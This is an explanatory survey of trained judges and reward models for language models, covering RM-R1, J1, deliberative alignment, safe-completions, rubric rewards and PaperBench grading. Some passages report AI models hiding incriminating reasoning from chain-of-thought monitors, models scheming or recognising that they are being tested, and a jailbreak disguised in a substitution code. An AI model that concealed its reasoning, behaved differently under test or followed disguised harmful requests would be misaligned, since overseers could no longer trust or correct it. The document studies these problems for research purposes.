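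The team first trained the judge to imitate reasoned judgments that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for about 8,700 pairs of answers. About a quarter of these judgments reached the wrong verdict, mostly on the harder chat cases, so the team gave OpenAI's o3 model the correct verdicts and had it rewrite them. Some of the rewrites may therefore have justified the given verdict without really checking the answers, a problem Mahan and colleagues had also run into. The team then trained the judge with reinforcement learning on another 64,000 pairs.

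On RewardBench, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 85.8% before any training. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 89.5%. Adding instructions to write a rubric raised it to 90.1%, then sorting the cases raised it to 90.8%, and the imitation stage raised it to 91.4%. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, although it supplied two-thirds of the gain. Skipping the imitation stage also made training less stable. The 14-billion-parameter model trained without it wrote steadily longer judgments, and its reward dropped sharply near the end of training.

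The RM-R1 paper illustrates the effect of the imitation stage with a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A only lists 11 symptoms, while answer B explains seven. A judge trained without the imitation stage gave 40% of the weight to relevance and 30% each to comprehensiveness and clarity, and chose A. RM-R1, which was trained with that stage, gave 40% to accuracy, wrote that skin lesions and vision loss are not typical of the disease, and chose B, the answer labeled as better.

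Some of this reasoning is wrong, although it looks like the kind of check a careful overseer would make. Sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, and medical references commonly list vision problems among its effects. The judge also did not object to B's claim that the disease causes dark patches on the hands and feet, which are not a standard symptom. An overseer with a medical textbook might still prefer B for its explanations, but would not give RM-R1's reasons, and the reward was the same whether or not those reasons were right.

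RM-R1 did best on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small errors and ignores differences in style. The 32-billion-parameter judge scored 79.1% there, against 70.9% for a leading scalar model with 70 billion parameters. On RewardBench, however, the scalar model scored higher, 95.1% to 91.4%. A version of RM-R1 built on a model that could already reason at length reached 91.8% on RM-Bench's mathematics questions and 74.1% on its programming questions. The best of the rival judges, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 73.9% and 63.7%.

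### How much the reasoning adds

Competing judges differ in their training data and starting models as well as in whether they reason. A fairer test is to train two judges from the same starting model on the same labels, one to reason before naming the winner and the other to name it immediately. Chen and colleagues ran this comparison, as did two other teams.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (Guo, Chi and colleagues, 2025) trained models that already reasoned at length, without example judgments to imitate, using the same reward of +1 or −1. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) first trained its judge to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on 707 varied and difficult cases, then optimised it on existing sets of human preferences, one with fewer than 10,000 pairs.

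| Judge | Benchmark | Names the winner at once | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 32 billion parameters | RewardBench | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| RM-R1, 32 billion parameters | RM-Bench | 75.4% | 79.1% |
| RM-R1, 32 billion parameters | RMB | 65.9% | 73.0% |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32 billion | RewardBench | 90.4% | 91.2% |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32 billion | PandaLM Test (human labels) | 76.7% | 78.8% |
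| Think-J, 7 billion | RewardBench | 83.5% | 85.3% |

Reasoning raised the average in every row, but by less than two points on RewardBench, and some category scores fell. Guo and colleagues' larger judge rose from 90.9% to 98.3% on RewardBench's reasoning questions but fell from 85.1% to 81.1% on its hard chat questions. Think-J beat a scalar model trained on the same human preferences by 8 points with Qwen as the starting model, but by only 0.2 with Llama.

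J1 shows a similar split between checkable questions and people's preferences. Whitehouse's team at Meta trained Llama judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On the PPE questions with checkable answers, training raised the larger judge's score from 65.7% to 72.9%. On the PPE pairs that users of a public website had voted on, its score rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%, below the 68.3% of DeepSeek's much smaller scalar model. The smaller J1 judge improved by about four points on both sets. For the larger judge, learning to think helped it find the right answer but barely helped it predict which answer people would vote for. Users' votes may be noisy, or a judge that checks facts may be catching errors that the voters missed, and the benchmark can't distinguish these explanations.

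Whitehouse and colleagues also addressed position bias, which DeepSeek had handled by shuffling the answers. They showed J1 each pair in both orders and, in one version, rewarded it only if it was right both times. For the smaller judge, this cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order from 36.8% to 28.7% on the checkable PPE questions. Another version reads one answer at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. The team trains it on the same pairs, rewarding it when it gives the better answer a higher score. Scoring the answers separately removes the effect of order, but the judge gave both answers the same score in 9.4% of pairs.

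There is less evidence that longer thinking produces better verdicts. Chen and colleagues trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter judge with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens (pieces of words), and average accuracy rose with the limit. However, J1's smaller judges came to use around 500 tokens, or fewer than 400 words, without any pressure to be brief. Huang and colleagues observed that longer thinking did not necessarily make Think-J more accurate. A high limit may help mainly by leaving room to finish solving difficult problems.

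Small differences between these judges may also be due to chance. Whitehouse and colleagues tried giving a wrong verdict a negative reward instead of zero. In the GRPO formula above, dividing by the standard deviation cancels this change, but the judges trained with the two rewards differed by 2.6 points on RM-Bench and 6.3 points on a test with 205 pairs. If J1 used the same formula, those gaps are due to chance.

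### Thinking only when the first impression is uncertain

A judge that reasons at length about every comparison wastes time on easy ones. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained a judge that gives an immediate verdict and reasons at length only if its confidence is low. The team, from Fudan University and the Chinese company Meituan, used 20,000 of the pairs that Chen's team had collected and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

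They first trained the model to name the better answer, "A" or "B", as its first token. The loss has the same Bradley-Terry form used for scalar models, plus a penalty for giving probability to any other token. They then added the word "tie" to the end of the prompt as a signal to start reasoning, and used GRPO to train the judgments that followed. Both modes use the same network, so after a fast verdict the judge can reuse its computation on the prompt and process only one more token before reasoning.

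Two measures decide whether it does so. The first is the gap between the probabilities of the two verdicts,

C1 = |P(A) − P(B)|.

The second measure, C2, is the average of −log P(w) over the 20 most likely tokens w other than "A" and "B". A low C2 means that more probability is going to irrelevant tokens, which the team treats as a further sign of uncertainty. The judge reasons only if both measures fall below their thresholds. Each threshold is the measure's average over the training cases that the fast mode judged correctly. For the larger model, the C1 threshold was 0.642. If P(A) is 0.95 and P(B) is 0.04, C1 is 0.91 and the judge answers without reasoning. If they are 0.60 and 0.39, C1 is 0.21 and the judge reasons if C2 is also below its threshold.

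Wu and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter judge on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.

| Benchmark | Always fast | Always slow | Hybrid | Tokens saved by hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 39.1% |
| RM-Bench | 80.3% | 88.2% | 87.9% | 22.3% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 6.2% |
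| Average | 77.6% | 84.2% | 84.3% | 22.5% |

The hybrid judge was as accurate as reasoning on every case and used over a fifth fewer tokens. Average time per case fell from 26.1 to 19.1 seconds, whereas a fast verdict alone takes about 0.12 seconds. The hybrid stopped after its fast verdict in 39% of all cases, including 60% of the safety questions on RM-Bench, 27% of the programming questions on RM-Bench, and fewer than 10% of the cases on JudgeBench. It rarely stopped too soon, doing so on only 64 of the 1,523 fast errors that slow reasoning would have corrected.

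The fast and slow modes disagreed in 16% of cases on RM-Bench and 44% on JudgeBench. On RM-Bench, slow thinking corrected 952 fast verdicts and made 331 correct ones wrong, so about a quarter of the reversals were for the worse. On JudgeBench, it made 180 corrections and 127 new errors, although another breakdown in the same paper lists only 135 corrections. The slow mode starts from the word "tie" and isn't given the fast verdict, so it isn't revising a first answer as Evans's participants did.

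Two other results suggest that much of the judges' accuracy still comes from prediction. Training the fast mode before the slow mode raised the larger model's slow-mode scores by 4.3 points on RewardBench, 4.8 on RM-Bench and 1.7 on JudgeBench. Wu and colleagues think that learning to judge intuitively gives the later reasoning a stable foundation, but the reasoning could also be partly elaborating a guess that the network has already learned to make. A scalar model, which writes no reasoning, can also come close to the hybrid if it is trained on enough labels. Skywork-Reward-V2, built on the same Qwen3 model, averaged 83.2% on the three benchmarks, 1.1 points below the hybrid. Its developers used about 20 million annotations, a thousand times as many as Wu's team.

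### Slow thought trained on quick labels

All of these judges learn to reproduce their labels, so the value of their reasoning depends on how people or programs made those labels.

For RM-R1, Chen and colleagues assembled about 72,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. About a tenth came from HelpSteer2, a collection of ratings by human annotators. Most of the rest were synthetic, including 8,000 pairs that contrast a working program with a version in which a model had planted a bug. In one large source, the rejected answers always contained a formatting marker that the preferred answers lacked. A judge could have picked the preferred answer just by looking for the marker, so the team removed those pairs, which made up about 30% of the collection they came from.

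The other teams relied on people to different degrees. J1's training data contains no human verdicts. A model made worse answers to users' requests by altering the requests and answering the altered versions. Guo and colleagues gathered about 420,000 pairs, of which OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled 80,000 and a program that checks answers labelled 180,000. Think-J learned from two collections of human preferences. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report how long the human annotators spent on a pair or what they could look up.

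If the labels come from quick judgments, training could teach a judge to think at length about what a hasty annotator would prefer. Suppose the label for the Everest answers came from a hurried annotator who preferred A. Of the same seven attempts, the two that chose A would now have an advantage of 1.58 each, and the five that chose B would have −0.63 each. Training would then make the judge less likely to notice the wrong temperature, or teach it to notice the error and ignore it because the annotator would have missed it.

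A judge might openly try to predict what the annotator will prefer. Chen and colleagues list "inferring a judge's latent evaluation criteria" among the kinds of thinking that preference judgments require. That could mean working out what a good answer needs or what the annotator tends to like, and the reward is the same for both. The problem would be harder to detect in a judge that stops thinking once it is confident. After training on enough quick labels, its fast mode might be almost certain that one answer is better, so it would never start to check.

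GRPO offers some protection against wrong labels. If all seven attempts choose B, a label that favours A has no effect, because all the rewards are equal. Wrong labels therefore do most harm when the judge's attempts already disagree. This may partly explain a result from Huang and colleagues, who divided one human preference dataset into four groups by estimated label quality. On the two better groups, a scalar model matched or beat Think-J. On the two worse ones, its accuracy dropped sharply, even below chance, while Think-J's stayed fairly stable. But a judge that tolerates poor labels may still be misled by hurried ones. Careless mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of cases, but they won't if hurried readers consistently prefer long and confident answers.

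The best reply to this worry is that developers can choose better labels. When the label comes from an answer key or a planted bug, matching it means being right, and the most reliable way to be right is to work through the problem. Long thought is then rewarded for finding errors. The large gains on mathematics and programming fit this reply, as does J1's improvement on checkable questions. For questions without a key, experts with time to investigate could supply equally demanding labels, and a judge that matched them would be approximating a considered verdict. But such labels are expensive, as Evans and colleagues pointed out.

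It is less clear that skill learned on checkable questions carries over to questions that can't be checked. Guo's larger judge got worse on hard chat questions even though it improved at reasoning, and J1's larger judge hardly improved at predicting users' votes. Training also relied less on checkable questions than the size of the datasets suggests. Program-labelled pairs were the largest group in Guo's collection, but they supplied only an eighth of the larger judge's training cases and none of the smaller judge's.

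### Rewarding the analysis as well as the verdict

Better labels would still leave the judge's reasoning ungraded. In *ReflectRM*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap by training a judge to compare written analyses as well as answers. The team, from Baidu and Tsinghua University, took human preferences from the HelpSteer3 collection and had a Qwen3 model judge each pair of answers eight times. When some of the verdicts were right and others wrong, they paired an analysis from a right judgment with one from a wrong judgment. They then trained the model to pick the better answer (13,700 cases) and the better analysis (3,400 cases).

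The finished judge writes eight judgments and selects as an anchor the one whose least probable words have the highest average log-probability. It then compares each of the other seven analyses with the anchor's and keeps the judgments whose analyses it considers better. The final verdict is a majority vote among the judgments it kept. The judge adds the anchor to the vote if there is a tie or if it kept none of the others.

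For the 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 72.7% before training, 73.5% after ordinary training on verdicts, and 76.4% with the full method. Part of this gain comes from making eight attempts and seven comparisons. When the team kept the same number of judgments but picked them at random, average accuracy on RewardBench and RMB fell by 1.0 point. That drop is a better estimate of what choosing among the analyses adds. Practice at comparing analyses also improved the judge's single verdicts, which were 80.3% accurate on the same two benchmarks, compared with 79.1% for a judge trained on an equal number of ordinary cases.

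The effect on consistency was larger. Qin and colleagues counted a verdict as correct only if the judge gave it in both orders of the answers. By this measure, the smaller model rose from 54.3% to 64.5%, compared with 59.7% for ordinary training. They argue that critiquing its own analyses leads the judge to follow its reasoning instead of the order of the answers. On the pairs that website users had voted on, however, the 8-billion-parameter model did no better with the full method (64.0%) than with ordinary training (64.5%).

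Nobody graded the analyses that ReflectRM compares, so the "better" one in each training pair is whichever ended in the labelled verdict. Qin and colleagues argue that the judge only has to recognise which of two analyses is more reasonable, which lowers the risk of rewarding reasons invented after the fact. This is plausible when the label is right and only a sound argument leads to it. In the Everest case, an analysis that chose B because A was padded would rank above one that checked the temperature but misread the table and chose A. If the label came from a hurried reader, an analysis that praised A's cooking times would rank above one that found the error. To reward good reasons separately from the right verdict, somebody would have to read the analyses and judge the reasons.

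## OpenAI's grader that reasons from a written policy

Nearly all the judges described so far had to infer what their overseer wanted from examples of preferred answers. An overseer can also write the standard down and have the judge read it before scoring. In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI describe doing this for the o-series, models that write a long chain of thought before answering. The written standards, which OpenAI calls safety policies or specifications, set out which requests a model should answer, and how, in areas such as privacy, erotic content and illicit behaviour. "Specification" is the clearer name, because in reinforcement learning a "policy" is the model in training.

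### What the judge reads

Training starts with a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has had no safety training. For each safety-related request, OpenAI gives the model the relevant specification and has it reason about the text before answering. A judge that is also given the specification scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones. It then deletes the specification from the remaining examples and trains the model to imitate them. Because the chains of thought refer to the rules, the model learns the rules and can recall them later. In the second stage, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using the same judge's scores for its answers to more requests as the reward.

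| Stage | What the judge reads | What its score does |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing examples to imitate | Specification, request, chain of thought, answer | Keeps or discards the example |
| Reinforcement learning | Specification, request, answer | Rewards the answer |

Nobody labels the answers or the reasoning by hand. In Constitutional AI, an earlier method from Anthropic, a model also judges answers against written principles, but the model being trained learns only from the resulting labels, not from the text of the principles.

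The judge doesn't see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning because penalising a model for bad thoughts can teach it to hide them and still act on them, according to BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. In Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls a history teacher who graded pupils' reflections on how they had done their homework. The pupils wrote about seeking out new primary sources when they had used Wikipedia. The drawback of hiding the chain of thought from the judge is that the reward ignores the reasoning, as it does in outcome-only training. Hiding it also doesn't guarantee that the model will keep reasoning candidly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and OpenAI is still investigating what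 this implies.

OpenAI tested o1 on disguised harmful requests and on harmless requests that sound dangerous. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all did worse on the two tests taken together. In one example, a user asked in a simple letter-substitution code how to take payments that the police couldn't trace. The model decoded the request, compared it with the rules on helping people break the law, and refused. However, the newsletter writer Zvi points out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had designed such disguises to fool models without this training. The models also differed in many ways besides their safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the judge contributed.

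OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research later tried the method against "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The Decoder reports that the models showed signs of knowing they were being tested, which makes the results hard to trust.

### One borderline request

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of the method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. In one example, a user tersely asks for the electrical details needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, and gives no reason. The user could be a fireworks technician or somebody building a bomb. OpenAI's o3, which had learned either to comply or to refuse, supplied the details, but it refused when the same request began with "Tell me how to light".

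OpenAI's older specification for illicit behaviour was based on whether the request sought, or closely resembled, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. That depends on the user's intent, and a short request reveals little about it. OpenAI therefore rewrote the specification to focus on whether the answer would make it materially easier to cause harm.

A judge applying the new text would first take the specification for the request's category, here illicit wrongdoing. It would then look in the answer for step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas for committing the harm. A full set of electrical values is highly actionable whoever asked for it, while a general account of why professionals use certified equipment is not. Finally, the judge gives a safety score s between 0 and 1, with the middle of the scale for minor or borderline violations. A second reward model gives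 a helpfulness score h on the same scale, and counts useful alternatives and well-explained refusals as help. The reward is

r = h · s.

The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Safety s | Helpfulness h | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every value | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Refuses in one line | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Explains the principle and gives a few values | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Withholds the values, points to safety standards and offers other help | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

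GPT-5 gave the last kind of answer. It referred the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

Multiplying the scores lets helpfulness make up for a small violation. If the third answer scored 0.7 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, its reward would be 0.63, higher than that of the fully compliant answer. Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as strict adherence to the specification, but this reward does not guarantee it. An overseer with an hour to deliberate would also want to check whether the user had a fireworks licence, which a judge cannot learn by reasoning about the text.

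To isolate the effect of the new reward, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in method. One was trained to either comply or refuse, and the other was trained with the new method. They used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users and had a reasoning model grade the answers. The new method made answers to ambiguous requests safer. On openly malicious requests, it raised the helpfulness of the safe answers by more than one point on a four-point scale, although answers to malicious requests about illicit behaviour became slightly less safe. Both training methods rely on specifications, so the comparison does not show whether a judge that reasons gives better rewards than one that doesn't.

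### Applying a text and simulating its authors

With this method, people deliberate once, when they write the specification, and the judge deliberates about how their words apply to each case. The authors may have thought about the text for months, but they have never seen the case in question. Let a(x, y) be the verdict that a faultless reader of the specification would reach, and let h_T(x, y) again be the overseer's considered verdict, here that of the specification's authors. The error in the judge's verdict v then has two parts:

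v − h_T = (v − a) + (a − h_T).

More reasoning about what the text means can reduce only the first part, which comes from misapplying the text. The second part comes from faults in the text itself. To reduce it, the judge would have to work out what the policy's writers would say about a case they hadn't foreseen, and sometimes depart from what they wrote. That would be closer to simulating the overseer, but it would also leave more room for the model's own views. The division is less clear in practice, because two careful readers can disagree about whether an answer "materially" lowers a barrier.

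OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal model that classifies content by reasoning from a written specification. OpenAI trained it by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments of how a specification applied. OpenAI uses it to screen what its products generate, and in some launches this kind of reasoning has taken as much as 16% of all computation.

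OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each judge received several specifications at once and got credit only if it matched the reference label on every one. Safety Reasoner succeeded on 52.2% of items and GPT-5 Thinking on 43.2%. An open model with 120 billion parameters rose from 32.5% to 46.3% after training for the task. The standard is severe, since with five specifications and independent errors, for example, 52.2% would mean about 88% accuracy on each. But even good reasoning models clearly misapply written rules fairly often. OpenAI also warns that the open judges' chains of thought can misstate the specification they are interpreting, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. One possible reason is that examples show what the policy's writers meant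 where their wording is unclear.

There is less evidence on the second part. Yuan and colleagues had three to five reviewers compare the two models' answers to each of 2,000 requests. The reviewers weren't shown the specification, so they mostly didn't know what OpenAI's rules required. They rated 90% of the new model's answers as safe, against 87% of the other model's, and found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Training against the specification thus moved the model in a direction that outsiders approved of. But the reviewers hadn't written the specification, and the experiment compared the two models without comparing the judge's verdict on each answer with a person's.

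By 2026 OpenAI was relying on worked cases as well as rules. It taught GPT-6 Astra to understand the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, through many varied examples of the Spec's principles applied to real situations. OpenAI hopes the model will develop judgment that carries over to new situations. This could bring a model's decisions closer to those the Spec's writers would make in cases the Spec doesn't cover, but only if the examples reflect the writers' considered judgments.

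### A rubric for each prompt

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI gave the judge a separate rubric for every prompt, rather than one specification to cover thousands of different requests. A language model wrote between 7 and 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. It worked from a reference answer, which the team treats as a stand-in for an expert's guidance. DeepSeek-GRM also uses different criteria for each case, but its judge writes them itself.

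If a rubric has k criteria, with weights w1 to wk, and cj(x, y) is 1 when answer y meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, the reward is

r(x, y) = [w1·c1(x, y) + … + wk·ck(x, y)] / (w1 + … + wk).

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They gave pitfalls, which an answer should avoid, a weight of 0.9.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A (long but wrong) | Answer B (short but correct) |
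|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: gives a boiling point near 70 °C | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Important: explains the effect of low air pressure | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Optional: mentions cooking times | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Pitfall: avoids false figures | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.34 | 0.90 |

These rewards are close to the scores that the careful reader gave after an hour. But the result depends on the rubric including the right temperature. If the first criterion accepted any boiling point, and the judge didn't detect that A's figures were false, A would earn 1.0 and B would still earn 0.90.

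The experiments support this concern. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GPT-4o-mini does not produce a long chain of thought. They tested the trained model on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, which has rubrics written by physicians.

| How the judge scored answers in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| 1–10 rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
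| 1–10 rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model can evidently write about as useful a rubric as a physician if it has a good answer to work from. In a separate experiment, using the same general criteria for every prompt worked less well than using criteria specific to each one, because the general criteria missed what each question required. All three rubric results in the table come from a version in which the judge reads the criteria but chooses the overall score itself. This generally worked better than the formula, so giving the judge some freedom in applying written criteria seems to help.

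Training with rubrics improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, compared with training with the judge but no rubric. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers in training and, in the main experiments, in testing, so some of the improvement on HealthBench may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. That can't explain the smaller gains on GPQA-Diamond.

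### When the text gives the wrong verdict

Zvi accepts that OpenAI's method is good at making a model follow rules, but doubts that it can be the main way to align a capable model. Getting an AI to follow fixed rules is a separate problem from finding rules that people would want it to follow. Zvi compares the method to telling somebody to slow down and work out how to comply with a rulebook, which helps only if the rulebook reflects what both sides think is right. The judge could also make matters worse, because each round of training will reinforce any mistake in the policy or in the judge's reading of it, with no person in the loop to object.

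A reader's comment on Zvi's post describes a case where following the manual would be wrong. Machines have stated limits on speed or pressure, but engineers usually build in a margin that the manual doesn't mention and operators learn about from each other. In an emergency, an experienced operator may exceed the limit to prevent a disaster. A judge with only the manual would reason correctly from it and mark the operator down, even though the engineers who wrote it might well approve.

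OpenAI's older rules on illicit behaviour are a milder example. They required the model to refuse any request that too closely resembled one for criminal advice, so a grader that applied them perfectly would have penalised even a general answer about how car thieves work. OpenAI later decided that such an answer could be useful and changed the rules to allow broad overviews of commonly known methods.

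That change is the best reply to the objection. People can read, dispute and replace a written rule, but when a judge has learned from tens of thousands of preference labels, nobody can point to the label that made it too strict. OpenAI often begins a launch with strict rules and relaxes them as it learns about the risks, and Safety Reasoner can apply the new wording at once. A model that has memorised the old specification is harder to correct, because it needs new examples and more training. The reply assumes that somebody notices the bad verdicts, which is harder when the judge's reasoning follows the written policy perfectly.

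Who can amend the policy also matters. The original method used OpenAI's internal policies as its specifications, so outsiders could not inspect the exact texts that the judge applied. BlueDot observes that deliberative alignment provides no way of choosing the rules. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks who should have the final say once models play a large part in the economy and the armed forces. When he wrote, OpenAI's published text ranked above developers' instructions, which ranked above users' instructions. A company or a government could put itself at the top instead, and small differences in wording could then matter a great deal. Anyone attempting a coup would have to win over many people if models must obey "OpenAI employees", but only one if the chief executive has final authority.

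Alexander also discusses a proposal by Jan Leike, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, to train a model on debates among juries of ordinary people and have it simulate such a debate when it faces a difficult question. The model would then simulate the people who might have written a policy instead of applying a finished one.

### Unsafe answers that survive the training

Even a policy that everybody accepts is of limited use if the trained model does not always follow it. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six "student" models, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate safety reasoning written by seven "teacher" models, and then trained them further with reinforcement learning. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers, often after considering in their chain of thought whether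 to comply. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had first received an unsafe answer received safe ones more than half the time.

Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student's internal state at the end of an answer with that of the same model before safety training, and found the two more alike when the answer was unsafe. They infer that the unsafe behaviour comes from the original model. The similarity fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

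Their experiments are only indirect evidence about OpenAI's models. The student models were small and did not start out as reasoning models, and the judge was Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta that does not reason at length from a specification. Llama Guard filtered the examples, supplied the reward and also determined whether attacks had succeeded.

The finding suggested a remedy, which is to sample eight answers and choose the one whose internal state is least like the original model's. On three benchmarks, this cut successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35% after the imitation stage and 22% to 48% after reinforcement learning. It also lowered scores by about 8% on tests of mathematics and about 11% on tests of general knowledge. Choosing the answer the student was most certain of, which can help in mathematics, made attacks 46% to 87% more successful.

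## Model graders compared with experts who took hours

Few of the labels described so far came from people known to have deliberated at length, but those in *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) took experts many hours. *PaperBench* measures whether AI agents can replicate machine learning research. An agent reads one of 20 published papers and has to write code from scratch that reproduces its experiments. An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, so the OpenAI team built a model judge and tested it against experts' grades.

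### PaperBench's tree of criteria

The team spent several weeks on each paper's rubric, writing it with one of the paper's original authors. Each rubric is a tree whose root is the requirement that the attempt reproduces the paper's core contributions. The branches divide this into smaller and smaller requirements. The team kept dividing until an expert who knew the paper could check each of the smallest requirements, or "leaves", in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total.

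Before grading, the team runs the agent's code on a fresh machine and saves the output. Some leaves concern whether the code appears to implement part of the method correctly. Others concern whether a particular experiment ran, or whether its results agree with a finding in the paper.

The judge grades one leaf at a time. It reads the research paper, clarifications from the paper's author, the requirement and the relevant files from the attempt. If the files are too long to read together, the model first ranks them by relevance and keeps the highest-ranked. It then gives its reasons and a score of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The score for each requirement higher up the tree is the weighted average of the scores below it, as in Gunjal and colleagues' formula for a single list of criteria.

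Suppose a tree has only two branches. One covers the method, with a weight of 3, and the agent passes three of its four equally weighted leaves. The other covers the results, with a weight of 2, and the agent passes none of its leaves. The total score is (3 × 0.75 + 2 × 0) / 5 = 0.45. People chose both the requirements and the weights, so the judge does not have to determine how much a missing experiment matters.

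### How well the judge matched the experts

To test the judge, Starace's team produced partial replications of five papers, some from scratch and some by modifying the original authors' code. They graded every leaf by hand and treated those grades as the truth.

The share of leaves on which judge and expert agree can be misleading, because a judge that fails everything will look good when most leaves deserve to fail. Researchers therefore often use the F1 score. For the verdict "pass", it is

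F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of leaves that both judge and expert pass, FP the number that only the judge passes, and FN the number that only the expert passes. Say an expert passes 30 of 100 leaves, and the judge passes 24 of those 30 plus 8 others. F1 for "pass" is 48 / (48 + 8 + 6), or 0.77. The same calculation for "fail" gives 0.90, and the average of the two, called macro F1, is 0.84. A judge that failed all 100 leaves would agree with the expert on 70 of them, but its macro F1 would be only 0.41.

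Starace and colleagues reported F1 averaged over the papers.

| Judge | Long reasoning | F1 | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | Yes | 0.84 | $830 |

The team estimated the cost of an expert at $1,200, assuming 12 hours of work at $100 an hour. They chose o3-mini, which did much better than GPT-4o at about half the price. But the table doesn't show how much reasoning at length contributed, because the models also differ in other ways and the team ran the reasoning models only at high effort.

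The gain also depended on the kind of leaf. On leaves about matching results, o3-mini scored 0.94 and GPT-4o 0.83. On leaves about whether the code was correct, they scored 0.72 and 0.68. An expert can compare a log file with a published finding mostly by looking, but probably needs more thought to work out whether a program does what a paper describes. The reasoning model, o3-mini, had its lowest score and its smallest lead over GPT-4o on the leaves about code.

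Starace and colleagues call the judge a reasonable stand-in for a human judge, though less accurate than an expert. They don't report how often two experts agree, so it is hard to say how much room for improvement 0.83 leaves. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports both expert-expert and expert-model agreement for a related task, judging how well AI agents design experiments. Two experts' scores correlated at 0.73 with each other, and at 0.41 and 0.54 with the model judge's. With only 60 cases, the uncertainty ranges overlap, but the estimates suggest the judge was still some way from replacing an expert.

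The experts may also have spent little time on each verdict. PaperBench has an average of 416 leaves per paper, so 12 hours of grading would allow less than two minutes per leaf, and 30 hours would allow just over four. Much of the time presumably went into understanding the paper and the code. The "tens of hours" therefore consist of hundreds of short judgments by someone well prepared to make them, and the T in h_T may be only a few minutes for a single leaf.

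### Physicians who disagree with each other

HealthBench, the OpenAI collection of medical conversations that Gunjal and colleagues used as a test, allows a comparison between a model grader and many more experts. Of the 262 physicians who contributed to it, 186 helped check its model grader, GPT-4.1. They read chatbots' replies and decided whether each met a given criterion, such as referring an emergency to hospital. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 judgments, which cover 34 criteria. In 94% of cases, exactly two physicians judged the same reply on the same criterion.

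GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Its macro F1 against them was 0.709, while theirs against each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation. However, GPT-4.1 writes only a short explanation before its verdict, so this result provides little evidence about long deliberation. The score may also be inflated, since OpenAI had tuned the prompts and the benchmark to this grader, as *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) notes. Borgohain and Mariathas don't report how long the physicians spent on each judgment.

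The physicians split on 22.5% of cases, which limits how well any grader can score. Suppose every case has a right answer, each physician gives it with probability q, and their errors are independent. Two physicians then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

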